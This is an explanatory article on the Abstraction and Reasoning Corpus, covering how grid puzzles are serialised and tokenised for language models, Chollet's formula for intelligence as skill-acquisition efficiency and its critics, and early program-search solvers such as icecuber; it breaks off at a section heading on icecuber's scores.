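# The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus as a measure of general intelligence, and the role of representation in its difficulty

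## ARC puzzles and the three places where representation enters

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of small grid puzzles that François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published in 2019 to test general intelligence in both machines and people. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so each puzzle has its own rule and requires very little prior knowledge. The original collection is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, a harder collection in the same format, came out in 2025. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaces the still grids with interactive games. The organisation ARC Prize runs the contests and keeps the official scores.

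Since 2023, some researchers have made a second claim alongside Chollet's, that much of the trouble AI systems have with ARC comes from how the puzzles are presented to them, and that reasoning is only part of the problem.

A puzzle starts with a few solved examples. Each is a pair of grids, an input and an output, and one unstated rule turns every input into its output. According to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), a grid can have any height and width from 1 to 30 cells, each cell has one of ten colours, and the median grid is 9 cells high and 10 wide. The solver gets 3.3 examples on average. It then gets one more input grid, the test input, and has to build the matching output, including its height and width. The answer counts only if every cell is right.

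Chollet originally allowed three attempts per test grid, and the current rules allow two (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Some researchers, including Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, count only one. Percentages from different sources are therefore not always comparable.

### Public and hidden puzzles

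The 2019 corpus had 1,000 puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that Chollet kept private. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page now lists two hidden sets of 100 puzzles each.

| Set | Puzzles | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | Practice; mostly easier puzzles that introduce the concepts |
| Public evaluation | 400 | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | Tests of commercial models, since mid-2024 |
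| Private evaluation | 100 | Contest rankings |

The hidden sets exist because Chollet wanted the puzzles to be new to both the solver and the person who built it. A developer who has read the puzzles can solve them and write the answers, or rules close to the answers, into the program, so the score reflects the developer's ability rather than the program's. ARC Prize can only test commercial models by sending the puzzles to the companies' servers, which is why the set for such tests is only "semi-private" and the contest set stays offline.

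Secrecy has limits, though, because a hidden puzzle can be new to a model while its format and the kinds of rules it uses are familiar. When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, they sent it grids of bare digits and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The model's written reasoning still contained "Green" for 3 and "Magenta" for 6, which are ARC's usual colours. They take this as strong evidence that the model's training data included plenty of ARC material, but they cannot quantify how much that material helped.

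### A bar and a wall

Here is the first example of an invented puzzle. The puzzle resembles one of Chollet's illustrations, in which a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. In the files, a puzzle is just lists of whole numbers from 0 to 9, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* lets the user choose the colour for each number. Here, 0 is black, 2 is red and 5 is grey.

```
Input                Output
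0 0 0 0 0 0 5        0 0 0 0 0 0 5
0 2 0 0 0 0 5        0 0 0 0 0 2 5
0 2 0 0 0 0 5        0 0 0 0 0 2 5
0 2 0 0 0 0 5        0 0 0 0 0 2 5
0 0 0 0 0 0 5        0 0 0 0 0 0 5
```

When the grid is shown in colour, a person sees a red bar slide to the right until it meets a grey wall. But "move the red cells four places to the right" fits this example just as well. A second example with a gap of only two cells would rule out the four-place rule. A third with the wall on the left would also rule out "move right until contact", but would leave "move to the wall, whichever side it is on". Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, regards this surplus of rules that fit the examples as the characteristic difficulty of ARC.

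An answer scores only if every cell is correct, so a solver that copied the input unchanged would get 29 of the 35 cells right and score zero. Random guessing would almost certainly fail too, because there are 10^35 ways to colour a grid of this size.

Most of the systems that have made headlines on ARC are language models. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it, and produces text by repeating this. The pieces, called tokens, can be words, fragments of words, digits, punctuation marks or line breaks. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions match a large body of examples.

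A model of this kind takes in a single sequence, so somebody has to write the two-dimensional grid as a one-dimensional string. This step is serialisation. The usual way is row by row. With a slash for the token that ends a row, the input above becomes:

```
0000005/0200005/0200005/0200005/0000005/
```

Each row takes eight tokens, seven for the cells and one for the row end. The three red cells, adjacent in the grid, sit at positions 10, 18 and 26. Seven tokens separate each red cell from the next: four black cells, a grey one, a row end and another black cell. Horizontal neighbours have no tokens between them. A grid *W* cells wide puts *W* tokens between vertical neighbours, so at ARC's maximum width there are 30. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, tried digits and colour words, with commas, vertical strokes or nothing between the cells. If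 each separator is its own token, the gap in the bar puzzle grows from 7 to 13.

If the whole puzzle is given a quarter turn, the wall becomes a floor, the bar lies flat, and its three cells become three consecutive tokens. To a person, the rule is essentially the same. Xu and colleagues built rotated pairs like this and found that orientation affected the performance of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. Some later solvers exploit this. *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge*, a 2026 paper, describes a system that typically produces 40 to 80 rotated, reflected or recoloured versions of each puzzle, because the rule may be easier to find in one of them.

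A language model can relate a token to any earlier one, so distance alone does not make the puzzle impossible. But the model has to determine how many tokens separate a cell from the one directly below it, because that number depends on the grid's width. It is eight in this grid and eleven in a grid ten cells wide.

All of this assumes one token per cell, but some tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, merge digits. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) compares three. The tokeniser for Meta's LLaMA models gives each digit its own token, GPT-2's does so if a space precedes the digit, and the one for OpenAI's chat models merges neighbouring digits. If a tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, the second row of the bar puzzle becomes 020, 000, 5 in the input and 000, 002, 5 in the output. The moving red cell no longer has its own token. It is part of 020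 in the input and 002 in the output, which are simply different symbols to the model. In *Product of Experts with LLMs*, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) avoided this by cutting their model's vocabulary from over 120,000 tokens to 64, which left no merged digits.

The same input can also take the form of a list of objects:

```
Background: black, 5 rows by 7 columns
A: red bar, 3 high and 1 wide, top cell at row 2, column 2
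B: grey bar, 5 high and 1 wide, top cell at row 1, column 7
```

Only one number changes in the output list, with A's column going from 2 to 6, while six cells change in the digit grid. For a wall on the right, the rule becomes simple arithmetic, since A's new column is B's column minus A's width (7 − 1 = 6).

Whoever wrote this list had already interpreted the grid, deciding that the three red cells are one object, that the grey column is another, and that black is background. Chollet counts the ability to divide a grid into objects in this way among the "core knowledge" that ARC assumes, the small stock of notions that people have at birth or acquire very early.

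### Input format, built-in structure and rule language

"Representation" can mean three different things in the research on ARC, and arguments about it go wrong when people mix them up.

**Input format** is the form in which the solver receives the puzzle, such as a string of digits, a list of objects or a picture. Beger and colleagues point out that nearly all ARC tests of AI systems use the same format, a matrix of integers. In the human data they analyse, participants looked at coloured images and drew their answers in an editor. Comparisons between people and language models on ARC are therefore usually also comparisons between different input formats.

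Vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, can take the puzzle as a picture instead of text. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that this swap alone lowers accuracy. Images convey the overall two-dimensional layout well, but in a 20-by-20 grid models often confuse the cell at (5,7) with its neighbours, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

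A format can also add information that the puzzle's author never intended. Writing colours as digits, for example, gives them an order. Beger and colleagues found OpenAI's o3 model selecting cells by "the largest non-zero colour" in a puzzle whose rule depended on position, because the odd cell happened to have the higher number in both examples. The same mistake could occur in the bar puzzle, where "the lower number moves towards the higher" works until a puzzle has a bar of colour 8.

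**Built-in structure** is how a solver's architecture organizes its input before any training. An ordinary language model treats its input as a sequence. A designer can instead label every cell with its row and column, so that the red cells are (2,2), (3,2) and (4,2). Moving down one cell then always adds one to the row number, whatever the width of the grid.

Small choices in how a grid is converted into a sequence matter. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (2024) starts from a standard image-processing network whose wrong answers often had the wrong dimensions. The paper hypothesizes that the problem was padding, the blank filler that brings all inputs to one length, because the network added it after flattening the grid, when the second dimension was already lost. The redesign pads the grid in two dimensions before flattening it and marks the end of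 each row, since a model without such marks has to count tokens to find the edge. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) describes a simpler method. It places every grid on a 30-by-30 canvas, which the system reads row by row as 900 tokens from a vocabulary of twelve (the ten colours, padding and an end marker). The cell below is therefore always 30 positions later in the sequence, but a grid with only 35 cells still takes 900 tokens.

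**Rule language** is the vocabulary in which a solver can state a candidate rule. It is easiest to see in program search, where a solver tries many short programs built from a fixed list of operations and keeps those that turn every example input into its output. Chollet sketched such a solver in 2019 and thought that designing its language, with core knowledge written into the operations, was critical to progress in general AI.

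The bar puzzle shows why the language matters. If "move until contact" is one of the operations, the rule takes a single step. If the language has only "move one cell right", the first example takes four steps, and the resulting program fails on the second example, where the gap is two. Without some way to say "repeat until", that language can't express the rule. Longer programs also take more searching to find. Xu and colleagues count 42 functions in the winning entry of a 2020 contest. If any function can follow any other, 42 functions make 42 programs of one step and about 3.1 million of four. A general programming language such as Python can express nearly anything, but the bar rule takes several lines of code to find the red cells, find the wall, measure the gap and redraw the grid.

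Objects can enter at any of these three points, which is one reason the points are easy to confuse. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) describes a grid as a stack of objects on a background, each with a position and a shape. In *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023), the description of an output grid can also refer to parts of the input and compute with them, so "The bar's column is the wall's column minus one" is both a description of the output and the rule. Land instead has commercial models try each puzzle separately through text, images and code, reasoning that each route leads to different candidate answers.

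### Two questions

An ARC score is only the share of puzzles solved, so it does not by itself measure skill-acquisition efficiency. A fast learner and a heavily drilled system can get the same score, because it does not account for how much practice or built-in knowledge each one used. Chollet also acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had shown ARC scores to predict anything outside ARC, and that the puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts.

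Franzen and colleagues argue that language models often have the abilities ARC needs, and that the hard part is creating conditions in which the models can show them. The natural way to test how much of ARC's difficulty comes from representation is to present the same puzzle in different forms and compare the scores, but the results are harder to interpret. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* page warns that when a system has task-specific knowledge no human test-taker has, its score reflects the developer's cleverness. An object list from a tool designed for ARC looks like that sort of help. But people already perceive objects when they take the test, so the list could also be seen as giving the machine only what every human solver already had.

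## 2019: Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency

In most of *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet works out what a test of general intelligence would have to measure. He presents the ARC puzzles in the last part, as a first attempt to build such a test.

Two old ideas of intelligence are a collection of skills, each suited to a particular task, and the ability to acquire new skills. According to Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Chollet associates the first idea with Darwin and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and the second with Alan Turing and John McCarthy. Chollet favours the second, and defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it had to generalise. ARC Prize uses this to define artificial general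 intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.

### How developers can buy skill

For decades, AI researchers treated chess as a test of machine intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could only play chess. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

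Chollet explains why chess seemed like a good test of intelligence. People are born knowing nothing about chess and can play only a limited number of games in a lifetime, so a person who plays well must have learned the game efficiently, using general abilities that also help elsewhere. A machine can have chess knowledge built in or train on far more games than a person could play, so its skill at chess doesn't show that it has general abilities.

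Developers can give a system skill in two ways. They can build in the knowledge, in which case the programmers did much of the thinking, or they can supply training data until nearly every situation the system will meet resembles one it has already seen. At the extreme, a lookup table listing the best move for every possible chess position would play perfectly but could not generalise at all.

A system can get a high score on a task with any amount of generalisation, including none. Choosing a harder task doesn't help, because once developers know the task, they can build in knowledge or add training data until the system does well on that one too. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence has to control for both prior knowledge and experience.

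Using more training data or built-in knowledge to raise a system's skill is still reasonable when skill is the goal. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, worries that a field organised around learning efficiency would neglect the accurate systems people need now. That is a good reason to measure skill as well, but it doesn't make skill evidence of generalisation.

### What is new to the system and what is new to its developer

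An image classifier that correctly labels a photograph it has never seen has generalised in one sense. But its developers knew that users would show it cats and dogs, and chose its design and training data accordingly. Chollet calls this system-centric generalisation, because the situation is new only to the system. In developer-aware generalisation, the situation is new to the developer too. Chollet wants to measure this second kind because the developer cannot have done the generalising in advance.

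He also grades generalisation by how far it reaches:

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only situations that its programmer fully worked out | A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a known task, after dense training on similar ones | A classifier of cat and dog photographs |
| Broad | A wide category of tasks, including situations that nobody foresaw | A robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen |
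| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People |

In 2019, Chollet thought that machine learning had mostly stayed at the level of local generalization. A local system can handle the kinds of uncertainty its developers expected, such as a new photograph of a cat. The coffee robot also has to handle situations its developers didn't anticipate, such as a cupboard that opens the wrong way.

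### Algorithmic complexity

To turn the argument into a formula, Chollet needs a common unit for knowledge, experience and difficulty. He takes it from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

The algorithmic complexity of a string *s*, written H(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *s* on some fixed general-purpose computer. *Universal Intelligence* illustrates this with a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity because a very short program can print it by looping. The shortest program for a random string of the same length is almost certainly about as long as the string.

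Relative complexity, H(s|t), is the length of the shortest program that produces *s* when given *t* as input. It is about equal to H(s) if *t* is irrelevant, and close to zero if *t* contains everything needed to produce *s*. The difference between H(s) and H(s|t) is the amount of information *t* contains about *s*.

Programs are strings too, so the same measure applies to them. In the puzzle of the red bar and the grey wall, let *s* be a program for "move right until contact" and *t* a program for "move right four places". Both programs must find the red cells and redraw the grid. Turning *t* into *s* only requires replacing "four places" with "until contact", so H(s|t) is much smaller than H(s).

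### The formula

In Chollet's model, an intelligent system produces a "skill program" during a training phase, in which it encounters situations and receives feedback. The program then goes through the evaluation without further help from the system. Chollet attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that produced it.

Before measuring anything, an evaluator chooses the **scope**, which is the set of tasks that count. For each task, the evaluator also sets a **skill threshold**, θ, which is the score that counts as good enough, and a **task value**, *w*, which is a weight for how much the evaluator cares about reaching that threshold. Chollet acknowledges that these weights are subjective.

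A **curriculum** is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training. The formula includes every curriculum that gets the system to the threshold and weights each by its probability, p(C), so a favorable but unlikely curriculum gets little weight.

The remaining terms need some notation. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the threshold in the evaluation, and T the shortest program that performs as well as possible on the training situations. I₀ is the system before training, Iₜ is the system at step *t* of training, and Dₜ is the data it receives at that step. With this notation, Chollet's definitions are:

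```
Generalisation difficulty:  G = H(S | T, I₀) / H(S)

Priors:                     P = [H(S) − H(S | I₀)] / H(S)

Experience:                 E = sum over t of [H(S | Iₜ) − H(S | Iₜ, Dₜ)] / H(S)

Intelligence = average over tasks of
               w × θ × sum over curricula of [p(C) × G / (P + E)]
```

**Generalisation difficulty** (G) is the share of the solution that the initial system and the shortest program fitting the training examples together leave unexplained. This definition follows Chollet's formula. His text instead describes G as the share that they "explain", which does not fit his argument. Suppose every training example in the bar puzzle has a gap of four. The shortest program that fits is "move right four places", which fails when the gap changes, so G is above zero. With more varied examples, the shortest program that fits may be the true rule, in which case G falls to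 about zero.

A system that always picks the simplest program consistent with its data can therefore succeed only where G is zero, so it scores zero on this measure. Chollet accepts this because he does not regard fitting a curve to data as intelligence.

The version of G above is the developer-aware one, because it includes I₀. If a developer has already put part of the solution into the system, that part no longer counts as difficult.

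**Priors** are the share of the solution that the initial system contains. Only relevant information counts, so storing all of Shakespeare in a solver would not raise its P on the bar puzzle.

**Experience** (E) is the relevant new information in the training data, added up over the training steps. The formula counts this information whether or not the system learns it. If the system forgets something and then receives the same information again, the formula counts it again, so E can exceed 1.

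### A worked case

For a single task and a single curriculum, with *w*, θ and p(C) set to 1, the formula reduces to G / (P + E). If the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and the training-time program and the initial system together leave 600 of those bits unexplained, G is 0.6.

Two systems reach the same skill on this task. System A starts with 100 relevant bits and receives 200 more in training, so its P + E is 0.3. System B starts with 200 and receives 1,000 more, so its P + E is 1.2.

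```
System A:  0.6 / 0.3 = 2.0
System B:  0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5
```

A and B would tie on a leaderboard, but by Chollet's measure A is four times as intelligent as B on this task. A's total can be below 1 because any program that reaches the threshold counts, even if it isn't the shortest. B's total is above 1 because B needed some lessons more than once.

Priors can lower a system's score in two ways. Suppose A's developer builds in 300 of the 600 missing bits and nothing else changes. P + E rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and G falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so A's ratio drops from 2.0 to 0.5. A now has the same ratio as B, though it solves the task as well as before.

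The formula counts only information, so a system that needs a year of computing to process its data gets the same score as one that needs a second. Chollet mentions computation, time, energy and risk as other factors the formula could include. ARC Prize later adopted two practical measures of this kind, cost per task and, for ARC-AGI-3, the number of actions.

### Where representation fits in the formula

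The 300 bits that A's developer added could equally be a fact about the task or a helpful way of encoding it. This is a fairly direct inference from the formula. P includes anything in the initial system that shortens the path to a solution, and an encoding that already groups the cells into objects shortens it a lot.

In the bar puzzle, a program that starts from digits has to find the red cells, group them into one object, find the wall, compute the new position and redraw the grid. Suppose the program takes 200 bits, 150 of them for everything except computing the new position. A solver with a built-in tool for finding and redrawing objects starts with those 150 bits, so its P is 0.75. If it succeeds, it scores lower under the formula than a solver that had to work out the objects for itself.

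If the evaluator instead treats the object list as part of the task, the solution is a 50-bit program that works on lists, and the calculation omits the work of making them. Both versions of the task are legitimate, so the formula can't determine how to account for an encoding until someone decides where the task ends and the solver begins.

People bring their own encoding to the grids. The human visual system effortlessly groups adjacent cells of the same colour, which counts as a very large prior in Chollet's formula.

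### What ARC controls

Chollet could not compute priors (P) or experience (E) for people or machines, so he designed a test that requires only a small, explicit body of knowledge shared by all test-takers.

For this he drew on research in developmental psychology into "core knowledge". Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, cites a summary by Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, who describe four systems, for objects, actions, number and space, and possibly a fifth for social partners. Chollet's version for ARC includes the following:

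- **Objects**, which hold together, persist when something partly hides them, and affect one another through contact.
- **Goals**, since some puzzles make most sense as an agent on its way somewhere.
- **Numbers**, meaning counting, comparing, adding and subtracting small quantities.
- **Geometry and topology**, such as lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, and being inside or outside a shape.

ARC puzzles must not require language or facts learned at school. They rely on human priors because people can't set aside their innate knowledge when they take the test, so a fair comparison lets machines have the same knowledge. ARC Prize kept the rule against learned knowledge for the interactive games. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also excludes letters, digits, pictures of recognisable things and conventions such as green for "go".

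The other half of the design, with its few examples, separate rules and hidden puzzles, is meant to limit experience. The public training puzzles, by contrast, are meant to expose the test-taker to all the core knowledge the test needs, so that a system that starts without it has a chance to learn it (*ARC Prize 2024*, 2024).

ARC sets no upper limit on a solver's priors (P) or experience (E), and its scores account for neither. Pfister and Jud complain that the contests limited computing during the test but ignored all earlier training, and that some 2024 entrants trained on large numbers of artificially generated ARC puzzles.

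ARC Prize now makes a similar complaint about commercial models. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model generates new puzzles, solves them, checks its answers and trains on the successful reasoning. With millions of puzzles, this training can cover the space of possible puzzles so densely that the model needs little or no adaptation to solve a hidden one. The loop would work, and the scoring would not detect it. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally", but its direct evidence is Gemini's use of ARC's colour names, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

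Chollet himself listed several weaknesses of ARC in 2019. He had not measured its generalisation difficulty. He thought the format was too closed, since each answer is either right or wrong and the test-taker can't experiment. He also acknowledged that psychologists might have core knowledge partly wrong, or that ARC might capture it badly.

The missing measurement of generalisation difficulty may be the most serious of these. Within a single puzzle, G could be close to zero, because if the examples determine the rule, the shortest program that fits them is already the solution. Most of the generalising would then have to happen between the public puzzles and the hidden ones, and its difficulty would depend on how different the two sets are. *ARC-AGI-3* reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning, and recommends that future hidden sets differ in kind from anything public.

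### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The best-known earlier formula is Legg and Hutter's. In *Universal Intelligence* they define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is anything that sends the agent observations and rewards and receives its actions, so a game, a maze or a stock market would qualify. The formal measure is:

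```
Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of  2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)
```

V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, with a maximum of 1. K is algorithmic complexity, the same quantity as Chollet's H. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

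Deep Blue would score poorly on Legg and Hutter's measure. It earns a high reward in chess, but chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one, so it has a small weight. Deep Blue fails in nearly every other environment. Legg and Hutter argue that a very basic learner, which just keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations, would beat it.

Chollet's measure would also rate Deep Blue low, but because its builders supplied its chess knowledge rather than because it is narrow, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. The two measures would disagree about an agent whose developer has built in good strategies for thousands of simple environments. The agent collects reward from the first step, so its universal intelligence is high. Chollet's formula counts all those strategies as prior knowledge, P, which lowers the agent's score.

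They also disagree about scope. Chollet does not think a useful test can cover all possible tasks, and he cites the "No Free Lunch" theorems. Pfister and Jud explain that under these theorems every algorithm has the same average performance over all possible optimisation problems, so one that does better on some problems does worse on the rest. General intelligence therefore has to mean general within some range of tasks, and Chollet chooses the range that matters to people.

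Legg and Hutter avoid the theorems by giving simple environments more weight. They defend this with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. In their example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on performance across many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

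ARC also needs something like Occam's razor, because a puzzle has one right answer only because people tend to agree on which rule is simplest. That agreement may be part of what human solvers bring to the task.

### Can anyone compute it?

No program can calculate algorithmic complexity for every string, which is a problem for both formulas. One can approach the true complexity from above by finding shorter programs, but without ever knowing how close the estimate is. Gurevich proves that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of the true complexity. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call universal intelligence "only asymptotically computable" but still try to build a practical test from it.

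Gurevich's sharper criticism concerns the choice of programming language. Switching languages can change a string's complexity by up to a constant, which theorists usually ignore because it does not grow with the string. But Chollet divides one complexity by another, so the constant can greatly change the result. In one example, G is 1/100. In another language, where every complexity is a million bits higher, G becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, and the same task goes from nearly trivial to nearly maximally difficult.

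A million bits is an extreme case, and *Universal Intelligence* maintains that the constant is small for reasonable machines. But even a small constant matters for ARC, because the rules are so short. Adding 50 bits to both numbers in Gurevich's example changes the ratio from 1/100 to 51/150, or 0.34.

Changing the rule language affects comparisons between systems less than it affects the absolute numbers. If every complexity in the worked case goes up by 1,000 bits, G becomes 1,600/2,000, or 0.8. A and B still hold 300 and 1,200 relevant bits, but the solution is now 2,000 bits long, so P + E becomes 0.15 for A and 0.6 for B. The ratios are about 5.3 and 1.3, and A is still four times ahead. Real languages do not differ so evenly. A language with "move until contact" as a basic operation shortens some programs a lot and others not at all, which can change the ranking, so the choice of rule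 language is a problem for the measure as well as for the solver.

Gurevich accepts that one could fix a carefully chosen language in advance, but he doubts that the mathematics matters much to Chollet's approach and thinks it serves mainly as inspiration. That seems right, since Chollet proves no theorems with it and nobody needs it to run ARC. A rough version of relative complexity, using real programs in place of ideal ones, can still be useful. ARC-AGI-3's designers use one to check that two games are different enough. They ask whether one program can solve both games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If it can, the games are probably too similar.

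### Is it too human?

Chen objects that Chollet takes human intelligence as the reference point and so gives up on a definition that would suit any kind of mind. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) praises the same definition for being non-anthropocentric. Both are partly right. The formula doesn't mention people, but applying it can introduce a human reference point when the evaluator chooses the scope and the task values. ARC also introduces one through core knowledge.

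*On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)* (2020) treats the human focus as a strength because it gives researchers something they can act on. The blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) is less sure that AI needs human-like priors, and doubts that human minds work with "priors" at all. It also repeats an example of how specialised people are. They are good at finding the shortest route that meets some conditions but terrible at finding the longest, although the two problems are much the same for a computer.

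Pfister and Jud want to drop human priors altogether. They propose testing systems in unfamiliar simulated worlds, such as a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe, where human assumptions about objects and causes could be a handicap. Like Chollet's measure, theirs would reward efficiency, diverse goals and little prior knowledge, but it would not be limited to a human scope. The idea is appealing but so far only a sketch. Someone would still have to decide which worlds to generate, and Pfister and Jud concede that human imagination would limit the choice.

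Some of Chen's other objections overlook how Chollet's formula works. He says the definition assumes unlimited data and computing, but the formula divides by the information a system uses. He also worries that the definition would rank AI far above people, because AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of data points quickly. The formula counts information instead of time, so all that data would increase the experience term, E, and lower the score.

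Chen's point about learning curves is better. When one student learns faster at first and another overtakes later, the skill threshold chosen for the formula can determine which of them counts as the more efficient learner. Chen adds that children learn better than adults, which would mean that people become less intelligent as they grow up. The formula may well have that consequence. It is less absurd if one separates intelligence from knowledge, as Chollet does, but most people don't use the word that way.

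### One kind of puzzle

One can accept Chollet's definition and still doubt that coloured grids are a good test of it. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares several families of AGI definitions and warns that the skill-acquisition family risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. Aguilera Briones also examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and finds that only a performance-based definition, not Chollet's, supports it.

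ARC is only one test, while Chollet's definition covers any scope, and he never claimed that a good ARC score would settle whether a system is intelligent. But ARC is the only part of his theory that produces numbers, so in practice people treat its scores as the definition. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns, which makes a single scale from less to more intelligent misleading. Their objection would apply to a broader test as well. Chollet's formula averages over tasks and gives one number, so it would hide such a pattern.

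Pfister and Jud make the most detailed case that ARC is narrow. They argue that every puzzle has the same structure, in which the solver combines operations from a small, finite set of core-knowledge operations and checks the result against the examples before answering. A system can therefore try enormous numbers of poor guesses and keep whichever one fits. Solutions to most real problems can't be checked this way before acting. For example, someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine finds out only after the coffee is spoiled.

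Pfister and Jud also think that ARC spares the solver the hardest part of problem-solving, which is finding a useful way to represent the problem, because the solver already knows that it is looking for the simplest combination of known operations. This argument holds for a solver whose programmer has written those operations down, but it is less convincing for one that receives only digits and has to discover that there are objects at all. Even for the programmer, the list of operations is hard to complete. Pfister and Jud note that Chollet's description of core knowledge omits logical operations such as AND, OR and NOT, although several puzzles use them. Multiplication also appears, presumably because it follows from addition, but division and prime numbers follow in the same way, and it is unclear where a programmer should stop.

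## 2019 to 2022: Solvers with hand-written objects and rules, and how people do

Most early ARC solvers that had any success used program search, much as Chollet had sketched. They could only combine operations that a programmer had written in advance, so the programmer had to guess which operations the unseen puzzles would need.

Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, hosted the first ARC competition in 2020. More than 900 teams entered, and their programs had to solve 100 hidden puzzles. Johan Sokrates Wind won under the name icecuber, and researchers usually call the program icecuber too.

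### How icecuber works

Wind wrote 42 functions. Each takes one grid and returns another, for example by cropping it, recolouring it or filling in the inside of an object. Some functions need several versions, such as the one that erases a colour, which has a version for each of the ten colours. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* counts 142 versions in all and describes a run roughly like this:

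1. Icecuber standardises the colours and guesses the size of the output grid.
2. It applies every operation to all the puzzle's input grids at once, including the test input, and stores each resulting set of grids as a "piece".
3. It applies the operations again to the new pieces, up to four operations in a row. If two routes lead to the same piece, it keeps one copy. Two half-turns just give back the original grids, for example, so the search doesn't continue from there.
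4. It compares the pieces, of which there can be ten million, with the example outputs. If a piece matches all of them, its grid for the test input is a candidate answer.
5. If no piece matches, icecuber takes pieces that come close and lays them over one another, with some cells transparent, to get as near to the example outputs as it can.
6. It ranks the candidates by a rough measure of complexity and submits the top three.

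Wind left out functions that combine two grids because they would make the number of possible programs grow far too fast. The layering in step 5 recovers some of that ability with little computation by combining grids after the search has finished.

### Counting the programs

A language with *b* operations has about *b* to the power *d* programs of *d* steps. Icecuber's 142 operations give 20,164 programs of two steps, about 407 million of four, and about 58 billion of five.

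This arithmetic gives programmers a strong reason to keep adding operations. A 143rd operation increases the number of four-step programs by only about 3%. If it does in one step what used to take two, it shortens every rule that needs it by a step, and each step saved makes the search about 142 times smaller. "Move until contact" in the puzzle of the bar and the wall is one such operation. But every addition is also prior knowledge, so a solver that improves this way becomes less intelligent by Chollet's measure, as *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* points out.

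A programmer can instead choose very basic operations, but then the programs get long. *NSA* (2025) mentions hand-written programs that solve all 400 training puzzles, the most complex of which take up to 60 elementary steps. With only ten operations, there are 10^60 programs of that length, so no solver could find the right one by trying them in turn.

Some languages can't express the rules of most puzzles. *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI* (2024) describes one in which only 29 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles have a solution, so even a perfect search would score 7.25%.

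A solver can also fail by finding a program that fits all the examples but gives the wrong answer for the test input. Adding operations makes missing rules less common, but it also gives the solver more programs to search and more chances to find one that fits by accident.

One remedy is to let the solver extend its own language. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* tried this with DreamCoder, an existing system that turns fragments shared by its successful programs into new operations. It also trains a neural network to guess which operations a puzzle needs. DreamCoder started with 77 hand-written operations and could combine them in inventive ways. For instance, it had no operation for finding an object's perimeter, so it drew a border around the object, drew another around that border, and kept the part that overlapped the original.

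The network cut the number of programs DreamCoder had to try by a factor of about ten, but the new operations helped only a little. After trying 3.1 billion programs, DreamCoder had solved 70 training puzzles and 18 public evaluation puzzles.

### Icecuber's scores

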